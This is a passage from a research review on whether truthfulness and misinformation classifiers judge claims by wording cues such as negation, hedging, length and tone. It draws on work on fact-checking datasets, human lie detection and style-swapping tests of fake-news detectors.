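The Llama classifier trained on the full set did better than chance (50%) on ordinary wording, but when the cues were reversed, it chose the false answer almost three times in four. The cleaned set's smaller size cannot explain the improvement from training on it, because random subsets of that size averaged only 24.2%. In this case, then, the classifier had learned a shortcut from its training data. On ordinary wording, none of the nine classifiers changed significantly.

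The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hedging, because negation, hedges and length all change together. The reversed false answers are also awkward, because the writer had to fit at least two negations into a sentence that still asserts the myth. This may partly explain why the Llama and BGE classifiers stayed below 50% even after cleaning. Training a small classifier on fixed representations also involves much less training than fine-tuning a whole model, which could learn more or less of the shortcut.

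### Fact-checking datasets

The best-known fact-checking dataset in which wording gives away the label is FEVER, released in 2018. It contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia, and a model has to decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained the language model BERT on the claims without any evidence. It labeled 61.7% of claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label, and came within about 8 points of a leading system that used evidence.

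This happened because annotators made false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of the uses of "did not" were in refuted claims, as were 90% of those of "yet to" and 88% of those of "failed to". To check whether knowledge could explain the result, Schuster and colleagues trained another claim-only model twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so knowledge from the learned representations added little.

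They also tested whether models that did receive evidence were using the shortcut. For a claim such as "Tim Roth is an English actor" and its evidence, they wrote an opposite claim, that Roth is American, and invented evidence to support it. They then paired each claim with the other's evidence. Each claim was now supported once and refuted once, so its wording alone could not predict the label. The leading system's accuracy fell from 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.7% on the new pairs, and BERT's fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Some of the drop may come from evidence that contradicts what the models had learned about the real world. But the models improved by about 3 points when the researchers gave more weight to training claims that broke the link between phrase and label, which suggests that the shortcut caused part of the drop.

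Later datasets were designed to keep wording from giving away the verdict. While annotators were writing claims for *FEVEROUS*, Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) tracked the association between words and verdicts. They also told annotators whether the first claim in each group of three should be true or false, because annotators otherwise wrote mostly true ones. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) used real search questions instead of invented claims. For its dataset, now called AmbiFC, crowd workers turned the questions into statements and kept as many of the original words as possible. For example, "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild."

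| Dataset | Accuracy from the claim alone | Always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 61.7% | 33.3% |
| FEVEROUS | 58% | 56% |
| AmbiFC, three labels | 62.2% | 60.5% |
| AmbiFC, supported or refuted only | 71.7% | 68.6% |

Both methods seem to have worked, although accuracy can understate a leak when one label dominates, because a classifier that has learned something about the less common label may still gain little by predicting it. AUC doesn't have this weakness, so Namjoo and colleagues preferred it when they applied their six features to 13 other benchmarks. FEVER had an AUC of 0.578, and VitaminC, a later fact-checking dataset, had 0.550. The question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and made-up answers, was by far the worst at 0.973. Its made-up answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for its correct ones. The leak also affects HaluBench,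 another benchmark, because 10,000 of its 14,900 test items come from HaluEval.

### Style in the answers that models write

People wrote the answers in TruthfulQA, and their wording may give away which answers are true in ways that a model's wouldn't. Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023), in *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*, studied answers from GPT-3 instead. They measured 220 features of style, such as the number of adjectives or named entities, and trained a classifier to predict from these alone whether an answer was truthful. The classifier was correct on 75.6% of the largest GPT-3 model's answers to TruthfulQA questions.

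Of the 836 answers, 642 were false, so calling every answer false would have scored about 77%. For the three smaller versions of GPT-3, the classifier beat this simple rule by about two percentage points at most, which is weak evidence that lies and errors have a style.

The classifier also failed to transfer. When Lee and colleagues trained it on TruthfulQA answers and tested it on answers to elementary science questions, or the other way round, accuracy fell to about 25%. A classifier that had mostly learned which label was more common would score roughly this low, since most of the TruthfulQA answers were false and most of the science answers seem to have been true. Lee and colleagues report that it was often biased towards one label. The study is now mainly of historical interest, and it doesn't show whether the errors of current models have a recognisable style.

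### The same cue can point either way

A negation suggests that an answer is true in TruthfulQA but that a claim is false in FEVER. Longer answers are slightly more likely to be true in TruthfulQA and far more likely to be false in HaluEval. These cues come from how people built each dataset. For example, TruthfulQA's writers used negations to correct myths, while FEVER's annotators used them to make true sentences false. A model that learned the negation cue from one of these two datasets would judge the other less accurately. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on both, so their training data contained both negation patterns.

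A model that learned from TruthfulQA's wording would, if anything, trust hedged answers more, though the effect would probably be small. People worry about the opposite effect, and Raza and colleagues list hedged assertions among the marks of misinformation. In three other benchmarks (HaluEval, VitaminC and BoolQ), dropping the hedging feature barely changed the AUC. None of these four datasets gives a model much reason to distrust hedges, so if truthfulness training does teach models to do so, the habit probably comes from other data or from the people and models that grade answers.

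The cues in a dataset also don't fully determine what a model learns from it. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to grade answers to TruthfulQA questions. They trained it on 6,900 of their own reference answers and about 15,500 model answers labelled by people. GPT-judge reportedly agreed with human graders on 90% to 96% of answers from models held out of its training. But it marked some true answers false, and Lin and colleagues say it tended to misjudge qualified answers, such as one saying that what happens if you swallow powdered glass "depends on the size of the glass particles". Length may be the cause instead, because GPT-judge also struggled with answers of several sentences, which were rare in its training data.

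## What research on human lying says about verbal cues

If truthfulness training teaches models to rate hedged claims as less likely to be true, the reason may be that the people who label claims take hesitation as a sign of lying. Psychologists have measured for decades which cues accompany lies and which make people suspect a lie.

### Lies and sincere errors

In a typical experiment, college students lie or tell the truth, as instructed, about their opinions or about an event they witnessed. Researchers record features of each statement, and other people then guess which statements are lies. Whether a statement counts as a lie depends on what the speaker believes, so a true statement can be a lie. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, give the example of someone who writes that the Earth revolves around the Sun to appear informed, while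 believing otherwise.

Theories of lying predict verbal cues from what a lie demands of the speaker. Inventing a story takes mental effort, which could make it shorter and simpler. Liars may also leave out details that someone could check, or refer to themselves less to distance themselves from the lie. But many people who pass on misinformation believe it. These explanations don't apply to sincere errors such as the lightning myth, so we can't learn from research on lying how such errors sound. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) left studies of fake news and misinformation out of their review, *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, because they regard such studies as a separate field.

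### How well people detect lies

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truthful statements. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges without special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truthful statements but only 47% of lies, believing the other 53%. If believing a truthful statement counts as a hit, those averages give a d′ of about 0.20 and a c of about −0.18, which means very poor discrimination and a lean towards belief that psychologists call a truth bias.

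Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) reviews evidence that professionals who assess credibility for a living do no better than anyone else.

Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they strongly want to be believed. They suggest that observers expect liars to be anxious and tormented, although most everyday lies cause the liar little distress. An honest person who worries about being believed can look anxious too, and so lose credibility. Similarly, an AI model might doubt a true claim because it is hedged.

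### Weak cues or wrong cues

People might detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong cues or because the right cues are weak. Hartwig and Bond separated these explanations using psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which also underlies Laubrock's distinction between how valid a cue is and how a judge uses it. They measured both as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. They took data on the link between cues and actual lying from *Cues to Deception* (2003), a meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues that covered 158 cues in 120 studies.

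| What the speaker does | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Seems nervous | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Makes negative statements | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Makes eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Gives many details | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Seems plausible | −0.47 | −0.11 |

People mostly interpret cues to lying in the right direction. Across 57 cues, how strongly a cue correlated with people's judgments of lying and how strongly it correlated with actual lying were themselves correlated at 0.59, or 0.72 in studies that measured both on the same speakers. The two correlations differed significantly for 22 of the cues, and in every case the cue was more strongly related to judgments than to lying. The average cue also had a correlation of about 0.25 with judgments and only 0.09 with lying. Once Hartwig and Bond adjusted for that overall gap,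 only arm movements still showed a significant difference.

In the lens model, accuracy depends on three correlations, apart from anything judges notice that the researchers didn't measure:

accuracy = (how well the cues predict lying) × (how well the cues predict the judgments) × (how closely the two sets of predictions match)

For example, if the strength of the cues is 0.3, the judge's consistency is 0.7 and the match is 1, the product is 0.21, which is the typical correlation between people's judgments and actual lying. A judge who already weighs the cues correctly can improve only by applying them more consistently, and perfect consistency would raise the correlation only to 0.3. Hartwig and Bond found that the way people weigh the cues matches the cues' actual links to lying very closely, and they concluded that the weakness of the cues is the main problem.

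The larger numbers in the middle column don't prove that people overrate the cues. A judge with no other information does best by following even a weak cue every time, and the judgments would then correlate very strongly with that cue. But a judge who always treats hesitation as a sign of lying will disbelieve many honest people who sound unsure.

People are also poor at describing how they judge whether someone is lying. In a survey of 58 countries, avoiding eye contact was the most commonly reported sign of lying in 51 of them. But when people judge actual speakers, eye contact affects their judgments less than most other cues researchers have studied.

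### Hedges, certainty, detail and emotion

"Sounds uncertain" in the table is an observer's overall impression, which includes the speaker's voice. *Cues to Deception* separately covers three studies of tentative phrases, or hedges, which found slightly fewer of them in lies, though the difference was not significant.

*Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch and colleagues, 2015) pooled 44 studies in which software counted words in true and deceptive accounts, and it reports each difference in standard deviations. The last column uses a formula from Loconte and colleagues, Φ(g/2), to convert each difference into how often someone would be right using that cue alone if half the accounts were lies. In the formula, g is the difference and Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below a given point.

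| What the software counted | More common in | Difference | Accuracy from this cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different content words | Truths | 0.48 | 59% |
| Total words | Truths | 0.24 | 55% |
| Tentative words, such as "may" and "perhaps" | Truths | 0.13 | 53% |
| Words for sensory impressions | Truths | 0.06 | 51% |
| Certainty words | Neither | Not significant | About 50% |
| Negations | Lies | 0.15 | 53% |
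| Anger words | Lies | 0.27 | 55% |

Hedging words are, if anything, a very faint sign of honesty. Someone who treated them as a sign of lying would be right about 47% of the time. One possible reason is that liars avoid tentative language because they think it makes them less believable. *Cues to Deception* offers some support for this idea, because liars in those studies admitted to gaps in their memory less often than truthful people did.

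Liars used more anger words than truth-tellers, but there was no reliable difference in their use of words for anxiety or sadness.

Detail is the best-supported verbal cue. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity*, cite a difference of 0.55, with truthful accounts being more detailed, which would give about 61% accuracy. They add that practitioners often tell them the cue is of no use in their work. The software found almost no difference between lies and truths in how common words for time and place were, perhaps because counting such words crudely measures how much a person has described. Detail also isn't purely a matter of style, because adding a detail adds a factual claim.

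Even these modest figures may be too high. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used simulations to show that small samples, few studies per cue and a preference for publishing positive results could have greatly inflated many of the reported effects. If a researcher compares 20 lies with 20 truths, for example, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the real difference is 0.10, about the median in *Cues to Deception*, any such study that finds a significant difference in the right direction exaggerates it at least sixfold. Levine, a communication researcher and prominent critic of cue-based lie detection, goes further and calls cues "red herrings".

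### Classifiers trained on lies

Classifiers can combine many weak cues, and they detect lies much better than people do. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research on detecting lies from text and pooled the results of 3,653 models trained or tested on 97 datasets. Average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to a test with equal numbers of lies and truths. Trained human coders who score statements for detail and similar qualities reach about 70%, as do some special interviewing techniques, so Loconte and colleagues suggest that accuracy has a ceiling of 70–75%.

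More advanced methods have barely raised accuracy. Modern numerical representations of text did 1.5 percentage points better than simple counts of linguistic features. Fine-tuned BERT-type language models did 3.5 points better than simple statistical models, while large language models did 1.2 points worse, perhaps because researchers mostly prompted them without further training. The literature search ended in March 2025, so newer models may do better.

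The 74.4% figure probably overstates how well these classifiers recognise lying. About a quarter of the reports used a collection of hotel reviews in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A classifier can score well on it by learning to distinguish travellers' writing from paid workers' writing. Only 24% of the models were tested on a separate dataset, which lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on average. In some earlier studies, accuracy fell to chance when a classifier trained on one kind of lie, such as false opinions, was tested on another, such as false intentions.

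Velutharambath and colleagues tried to remove such artifacts by having the same people write both kinds of text on the same topic. Participants in Germany and the UK picked the statement they believed most strongly from a list of ten and explained why they believed it. They then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, and were promised a bonus for being convincing. None of the usual verbal cues correlated significantly with deception in the resulting 484 German and 402 English pairs or in an earlier German collection. Classifiers did little better than guessing on these texts, although a fine-tuned model scored close to 0.8 out of 1 on an existing dataset of true and false opinions.

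The cues also changed direction between older datasets. A software measure of how "authentic" a text sounds was associated with honesty in statements of opinion but with deception in descriptions of people's plans.

These results don't rule out very small effects. The 0.13 difference for tentative words corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07, which would usually not reach significance in 804 texts. The task also matters, since people trying to persuade may write much the same way whether or not they believe their argument. But the results suggest that much of the success of classifiers on other datasets comes from how researchers collected the texts.

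### Language models as lie detectors

General-purpose language models give mixed results. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave GPT-4o a few labelled examples and asked it to classify transcripts and reviews. They compared it with RoBERTa, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned on each dataset.

| | Court testimony | Descriptions of acquaintances | Hotel reviews |
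|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a few examples | 79.6% | 55.7% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 76.3% | 67.9% | 88.1% |

The hotel reviews come from the same collection of reviews by travellers and paid workers, which may explain why fine-tuning helped so much on them. The court figures also need caution, because the dataset has only 121 clips and its labels come from trial outcomes.

Velutharambath and colleagues asked several language models whether the writer of a text was lying. With a simple prompt, the models called most texts truthful, as people tend to do. When the researchers told smaller models to reason step by step, they called more texts deceptive than truthful. Larger models, including GPT-4o, tended to call texts truthful with every kind of prompt. On the paired arguments, no prompt or model did much better than chance, so the prompts mostly changed how readily the models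 called a text deceptive.

The researchers also collected the reasons one small model, Mistral-7B, gave for its mistakes. When it classified a lie as honest, it often cited an honest tone, emotional expression or a coherent story. When it classified an honest author as deceptive, the most common reason was that the author had misrepresented facts, although the prompt specified that authors could hold false beliefs and that intention mattered more than accuracy.

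Four texts about camels show how little Mistral-7B separated belief from fact. Two said, correctly, that the humps contain fat, and two said, incorrectly, that they store water. In each pair, one writer believed the claim and the other believed the opposite. Mistral judged all four texts honest and factually correct. Velutharambath and colleagues say that it often accepted false statements that sounded plausible or confident. That would fit the worry about confident falsehoods, but they didn't test the same claim at different levels of confidence. The model's stated reasons may also differ from what drives its verdicts, just as people cite eye contact but mostly rely on other cues. Mistral-7B is also far weaker than current models, which are much less likely to make this kind of factual error.

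### Training people to catch lies

Across 30 controlled studies, lie-detection training had a small to medium effect on accuracy. Trained people caught more lies but were hardly any better at recognising truthful statements. Suppose a trained person catches 57% of lies instead of 47% and still recognises 61% of truths. Their sensitivity (d′) rises from 0.20 to 0.46, and their response bias (c) moves from −0.18 to −0.05 because they have also become less trusting. Training that focused on what people say worked better than training in body language.

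Some of the benefit may come from taking a course at all, which could make people more attentive or more suspicious whatever cues it teaches. In experiments published in 2005, Levine and colleagues gave some participants bogus training, which taught them cues unrelated to lying. Valid training in nonverbal cues had little advantage over bogus training.

Hartwig and Bond argue that it is more useful to make liars and truthful people behave differently than to teach observers about cues. For instance, interviewers can make the interview more demanding, which should strain liars more than truthful people. Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such methods led to 71% accuracy, compared with 56% for standard interviews. People who judge written claims can't interview the author, but they can look for evidence.

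### Training people to resist misinformation

Inoculation against misinformation is closer to truthfulness training. People practise spotting manipulation techniques, such as emotional language or fake experts, and then rate true and false news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's (2023) re-analysis of *Bad News*, mentioned earlier, also covered *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. The original studies compared players' average ratings before and after the game. When the re-analysis separated discrimination from the criterion, it found that players had mostly become stricter and were no better at telling true items from false ones when the two were comparable.

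Later work is more favourable to inoculation. Leder and colleagues (2024) added a feedback exercise to a game and found that players became better at telling true news from false. Simchon and colleagues (2025) applied signal detection theory to more than 30 inoculation experiments and concluded that inoculation improves discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Inoculation therefore does more than make people stricter, although some games in their original form do seem to have only that effect.

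The choice of test items could account for part of the disagreement. For example, people might accept 60% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, regardless of wording. If a game then taught them to be stricter about emotional headlines, they might accept only 30% of the true ones and 15% of the false ones, but treat neutral headlines as before. Their ability to tell true headlines from false ones wouldn't have changed within either style.

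| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 60% | 40% | 0.51 |
| After, if 20% of true and 80% of false headlines are emotional | 54% | 20% | 0.94 |
| After, if half of each are emotional | 45% | 27.5% | 0.47 |

The same players seem to have improved greatly on one test and not at all on the other. The gain on the first test would be useful if false news is more emotional than true news where people read it. But the gain comes from a style cue, so it would disappear wherever true and false news are equally emotional. Experiments that report a single d′ for all headlines don't show whether a gain is of this kind or comes from a better ability to detect falsehood.

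### How far models resemble people

The strongest parallel between people and models concerns labels. Raters who judge statements by how they sound will call uncertain speakers liars far more often than the facts justify, and a model trained on their labels would learn to do the same. The risk is realistic because about a quarter of the reports in Loconte and colleagues' review used labels that researchers had inferred from indirect signs, including the impressions of crowd workers or experts. However, the 0.43 correlation in the earlier table is based on the overall impression a speaker makes, so it doesn't show that raters would trust a written claim less because it included "I'm not sure, but".

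People in lying experiments usually judge a stranger's opinions or experiences, so they have little to go on except the speaker's manner. A model assessing a claim about vaccines or boiling points often has the answer from its training data, which makes the parallel weaker. The two situations are most alike when the claim is new or obscure.

Models also learn from examples far more thoroughly than people do. A short course barely changes how well a person detects lies, but a classifier trained on thousands of labelled texts can pick up patterns no person would notice, including artifacts of how researchers collected the texts. So the small effects of training on people are no reason to expect small effects on models.

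Human research gives developers a reason to check the response criterion, or how readily a model accepts claims as true, when they inoculate models as Raza and colleagues did. Both people and the models that Velutharambath and colleagues tested started out too ready to accept claims, so some extra strictness could be an improvement, unless the models applied it mainly to claims that sound unsure.

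## Classifiers trained to detect misinformation

Misinformation classifiers provide the clearest evidence that training can teach models to judge claims by style. Experimenters control both the articles and the labels, so they can change which styles go with which labels and see whether the classifier's outputs change.

### Early work on style

In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) tested how much an article's style reveals about its truth. They used 1,627 articles from a week's output of nine political publishers, which BuzzFeed journalists had checked claim by claim in 2016. Their classifier, which used features such as common words, parts of speech and readability, distinguished hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) articles from mainstream ones with 75% accuracy, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common type. Within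 the hyperpartisan group, it separated true articles from false ones with only 55% accuracy, compared with 61% for calling every article true.

Hyperpartisan publishers produced 97% of the false or partly false articles, but most of their articles were true. The classifier correctly identified 89% of hyperpartisan articles and 62% of mainstream ones. If it were used to filter out articles that sound hyperpartisan, and those rates were the same for true and false articles, it would catch about 260 of the 299 false or partly false articles and wrongly flag about 710 of the 1,264 true ones.

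Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, argued that style is an even weaker sign of truth in machine-written text, because a language model writes in much the same way whether its output is true or false. They had a model add one-sentence answers to CNN articles, labelled each answer true or false, and fine-tuned a leading detector on the results. The detector reached 71% accuracy. On New York Times articles altered by adding and removing negations, it reached 53% after two changes and 65% after six or ten.

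The same kind of detector could also easily identify machine-written sentences. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) on detectors biased against text from language models. Such a detector might reject a true article because its author had polished it with a chatbot. The bias also complicates the experiments below, which all use language models to rewrite articles.

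### Swapping the styles of real and fake news

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) trained ten detectors on unaltered articles from three datasets. PolitiFact covers politics, GossipCop covers celebrities, and LUN mixes reliable news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the real test articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and the fake ones in the style of CNN. A detector that judged content alone would have scored about the same on the rewritten articles as on the originals.

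All ten detectors' F1 scores, averaged over real and fake news, fell by 9 to 15 points on PolitiFact, 3 to 6 on GossipCop and 13 to 32 on LUN. Wu and colleagues think the losses were largest on LUN because satire, hoaxes and propaganda each have a distinctive style, which the detectors had learned to rely on.

The paper's headline figure, a loss of 38 points, comes from LLaMA2-13B, which wasn't trained as a detector. The researchers just asked it whether each article was real or fake. The three models they tested this way lost between 9 and 38 points, so training on labelled news can't be the only source of sensitivity to style.

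The experiment has two other limits. Wu and colleagues didn't test articles that GPT-3.5 had reworded without changing the style, so part of the drop in performance may come from machine rewriting. They also report only overall scores, which don't show whether detectors more often labeled real news as fake when it sounded like a tabloid or fake news as real when it sounded like CNN.

Their proposed repair, SheepDog, makes style less useful during training. GPT-3.5 writes two new versions of each training article, one in a sober tone ("neutral" or "objective and professional") and one in a lurid tone ("sensational" or "emotionally triggering"). The detector then learns to minimise

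total loss = error on the original article + disagreement between its verdicts on the original and on the two rewrites + error in predicting what is wrong with the article

The second term penalises the detector if its verdict changes with the style. The third uses GPT-3.5's list of the problems with each fake article, such as a lack of credible sources. The table compares SheepDog with an ordinarily trained RoBERTa, the language model SheepDog builds on.

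| F1 score | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, original articles | 87.4 | 74.1 | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa, styles swapped | 76.2 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| SheepDog, original articles | 88.4 | 75.8 | 93.0 |
| SheepDog, styles swapped | 81.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 |

SheepDog recovers less than half of the loss on PolitiFact but all of it on LUN. It also does much better than RoBERTa on LUN's original articles, perhaps because the test articles come from publishers whose styles the detectors hadn't seen in training. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the rewrites. When Wu and colleagues left them out, the score on LUN with styles swapped fell to 53.3, but when they left out the lists of problems, it fell only to 84.8.

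### Reversing the cue

Unlike Wu and colleagues, who left the training data unchanged, Wan and colleagues built training sets in which a style cue predicted the label perfectly, then reversed the cue in the test set. They used 16 datasets of rumours, fake news and other false claims, with at most 1,000 items from each.

To test whether detectors rely on tone, the researchers had Llama 3 8B write a formal and an informal version of every text. In one run, all the true training items were formal and all the false ones informal, and the test set reversed this pairing. A second run swapped the tones in both sets, and they averaged the two results. A detector that ignored tone would keep its usual accuracy, and one that relied entirely on tone would score 0%.

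The researchers tested seven detectors. For two of them, they trained a small classifier on fixed text representations from the language models BERT and DeBERTa. Three others use methods meant to reduce bias. The last two, Llama 3 and Mistral, had no training on the task and were only asked whether the claim was true. The table gives average accuracy for four of the seven.

| Cue | BERT | DeBERTa | Llama 3, prompted | Mistral, prompted |
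|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 78.1% | 80.2% | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 6.7% | 56.4% | 54.3% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 6.4% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1% | 19.2% | 52.6% | 51.9% |
| Young or old author | 73.4% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 54.5% |

DeBERTa's score fell to 6.7%, so it usually gave the wrong answer, as a detector that had learned tone would. The three detectors that used methods for reducing bias did little better, scoring between 9% and 15% on tone.

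The training data must have determined which tone DeBERTa treated as reliable. A bias toward formal text left over from pretraining would have lowered its score with one pairing but raised it with the other. Its scores averaged 6.7%, so it can't have scored above 13.4% with either.

Machine rewriting can't explain the fall either. When Llama rewrote texts as a young or old author, human annotators couldn't tell the two versions apart, and the trained detectors lost only about five points. The rewriting also seems to have preserved the facts. Annotators saw texts paired either with their rewrites or at random, and judged with 91% accuracy whether the two texts in each pair described the same facts.

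Wan and colleagues also examined what the detectors had learned instead of truth. After training on texts in which sentiment was the cue, DeBERTa classified sentiment better in two unrelated datasets, although its training included no sentiment labels. The detectors also became more confident as their predictions got worse.

### Why the prompted models hardly moved

Wan and colleagues conclude that the prompted models are robust to shortcuts. But these models started at 54–59% accuracy, and guessing gives about 50%, so their accuracy had little room to fall. They were also never given the training sets, so they could not learn the cue.

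Averaging accuracy across the two pairings could also hide a fixed preference for one style. Suppose a model accepts 70% of true claims and 60% of false ones when they are formal, but only 50% and 40% when they are informal. It's right 65% of the time if the true claims are formal and the false ones informal, and 45% of the time if the pairing is reversed. The average is 55%, the same as if it accepted 60% of true claims and 50% of false ones whatever their tone.

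Other results show that prompted models can be sensitive to style. In *MANTIS* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a recent model, had an F1 score of 80 when judging original PolitiFact articles. Its score fell to 61 when real articles were rewritten in a tabloid style and fake ones in a mainstream style. The score of RoBERTa, trained on PolitiFact, fell only from 90 to 82.

### How strong the cues are in ordinary data

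The reversed design shows that trained detectors readily take a shortcut when one is available, but not that ordinary training data contain a shortcut this strong. In tests on AntiVax, a dataset of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, Wan and colleagues added training items that broke the link between cue and label, and DeBERTa's accuracy rose sharply as the share of these items grew.

They also ran a version of the experiment without rewriting. An automatic classifier marked each text as subjective or neutral in style. The researchers then trained DeBERTa only on items where style and label were paired one way, and tested it on items with the opposite pairing. For comparison, they trained it on random items from the same dataset and used the same test items.

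Accuracy was lower with the style cue in 8 of the 16 datasets, unchanged in 5 and higher in 3. Most of the test sets were tiny, ranging from 2 to 92 items. The two largest falls, to 0% and 14%, were on datasets that Wan and colleagues built by turning questions and answers into true and false sentences. About 90% of those sentences are neutral in style, so tying neutral style to one label gave most of the training items that label. DeBERTa could have scored close to zero by learning which label was more common, without using style.

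Sentiment had a more consistent effect, lowering DeBERTa's accuracy in 13 of the 16 datasets, though these test sets were also small. In both cases the wording was natural, but the researchers had chosen the training items so that the cue always matched the label.

The datasets are a better guide to how strong the cue normally is. Wan and colleagues list how many true and false items in each dataset are subjective or neutral. By these counts, a rule using only this feature would be right at most 61% of the time in 14 of the 16 datasets. In the other two, both news collections from the website Kaggle, it would be right 77% and 73% of the time. But subjective articles are more often true in one collection and more often false in the other, so the rule would have to be reversed between them.

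A detector can combine many subtler cues, so style may reveal more than these figures show. The losses that Wu and colleagues found are stronger evidence that detectors learn style from ordinary data, because they trained their detectors on unaltered articles. Those losses ranged from a few points to more than thirty, depending on the dataset, and were much smaller than the collapse in the reversed design.

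### Other repairs

Wan and colleagues propose a fix called SMF, in which a language model rewrites every text before training and testing. It can paraphrase the text, summarise its facts or make its sentiment neutral. When tone was the reversed cue, these methods raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 6.7% to between 49% and 53%. That is no better than guessing and far below the 80% that DeBERTa reached on the original texts, though the paper describes it as an improvement of more than 600%. Combining two of the methods worked better on AntiVax, where accuracy with the tone cue reached 79%. When the texts contained no strong cue, as with the author's age, SMF lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by two to five points.

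*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) describes AdSent, which works in a similar way. A language model rewrites each training article with neutral sentiment, and Llama 3.1 8B learns to classify the rewritten articles. New articles are rewritten in the same way before the detector classifies them.

*MANTIS* keeps the original articles in its training data and adds rewrites of them. GPT-5-mini writes six versions of each article: mainstream, tabloid, neutral, emotional, framed as public information, and framed as a bid for attention. At each training step, the detector, again Llama 3.1 8B, learns from the original and whichever rewrite is currently hardest for it to classify. New articles don't need to be rewritten, so the detector takes much less compute to run than AdSent.

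| Repair | Texts used in training | Rewrites new texts? | Score on misleading styles, same model without and with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SheepDog | Original, one sober and one lurid rewrite | No | F1 of 76 and 81 (PolitiFact) |
| SMF | Paraphrase, summary or neutral rewrite | Yes | Accuracy of 7% and 49–53% (tone, DeBERTa) |
| AdSent | Neutral rewrite | Yes | Not reported |
| *MANTIS* | Original and the hardest of six rewrites | No | F1 of 89 and 91 (PolitiFact) |

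The repairs use different models (last column). SheepDog builds on RoBERTa, which is far smaller than the Llama model behind AdSent and *MANTIS*. Tahmasebi and colleagues don't compare AdSent with the same Llama model fine-tuned on original articles, so AdSent's advantage over SheepDog may come partly from the larger model.

*MANTIS* does include this comparison. It takes the original articles that a detector classifies correctly and counts how many the detector misclassifies after at least one of three rewrites. The rewrites make fake articles look more respectable and real ones more sensational.

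| Share of correct verdicts lost | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, original articles only | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| SheepDog | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| AdSent | 8.6% | 12.9% |
| Llama, original articles only | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Llama, with a random rewrite | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| *MANTIS* | 7.5% | 5.1% |

Llama loses fewer correct verdicts than RoBERTa even when neither model was trained on rewrites. This fits the idea that models with more knowledge rely less on style, though the two models also differ in other ways. Training on rewrites helps further, and choosing the hardest rewrite helps more than choosing one at random. The PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles, so the gap there between AdSent and *MANTIS* is about one article.

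These results provide little evidence about the effect of hedging. GPT-5-mini wrote the *MANTIS* rewrites under instructions to keep any uncertainty in the original, and none of the other experiments varied hedging on its own.

### Whether real news recovers too

A fix to a classifier could raise its overall accuracy by catching more fake news, even if the classifier still rejects real news that sounds fake. The papers on SheepDog, SMF and *MANTIS* don't report errors on real and fake news separately. Tahmasebi and colleagues do for SheepDog and AdSent, on 45 real and 45 fake PolitiFact articles.

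| PolitiFact test articles | SheepDog: real accepted | SheepDog: fake rejected | AdSent: real accepted | AdSent: fake rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 88% | 96% | 84% |
| All rewritten as neutral | 69% | 98% | 91% | 84% |
| Real in tabloid style, fake in CNN style | 80% | 82% | 78% | 93% |

Rewriting the articles in neutral language made SheepDog more likely to label them fake. Its d′ stayed at about 2.5, but c rose from −0.10 to 0.76, so it detected more of the fake news and also labeled almost a third of the real news fake. AdSent's results hardly changed on these articles, as expected from a detector trained on neutral text.

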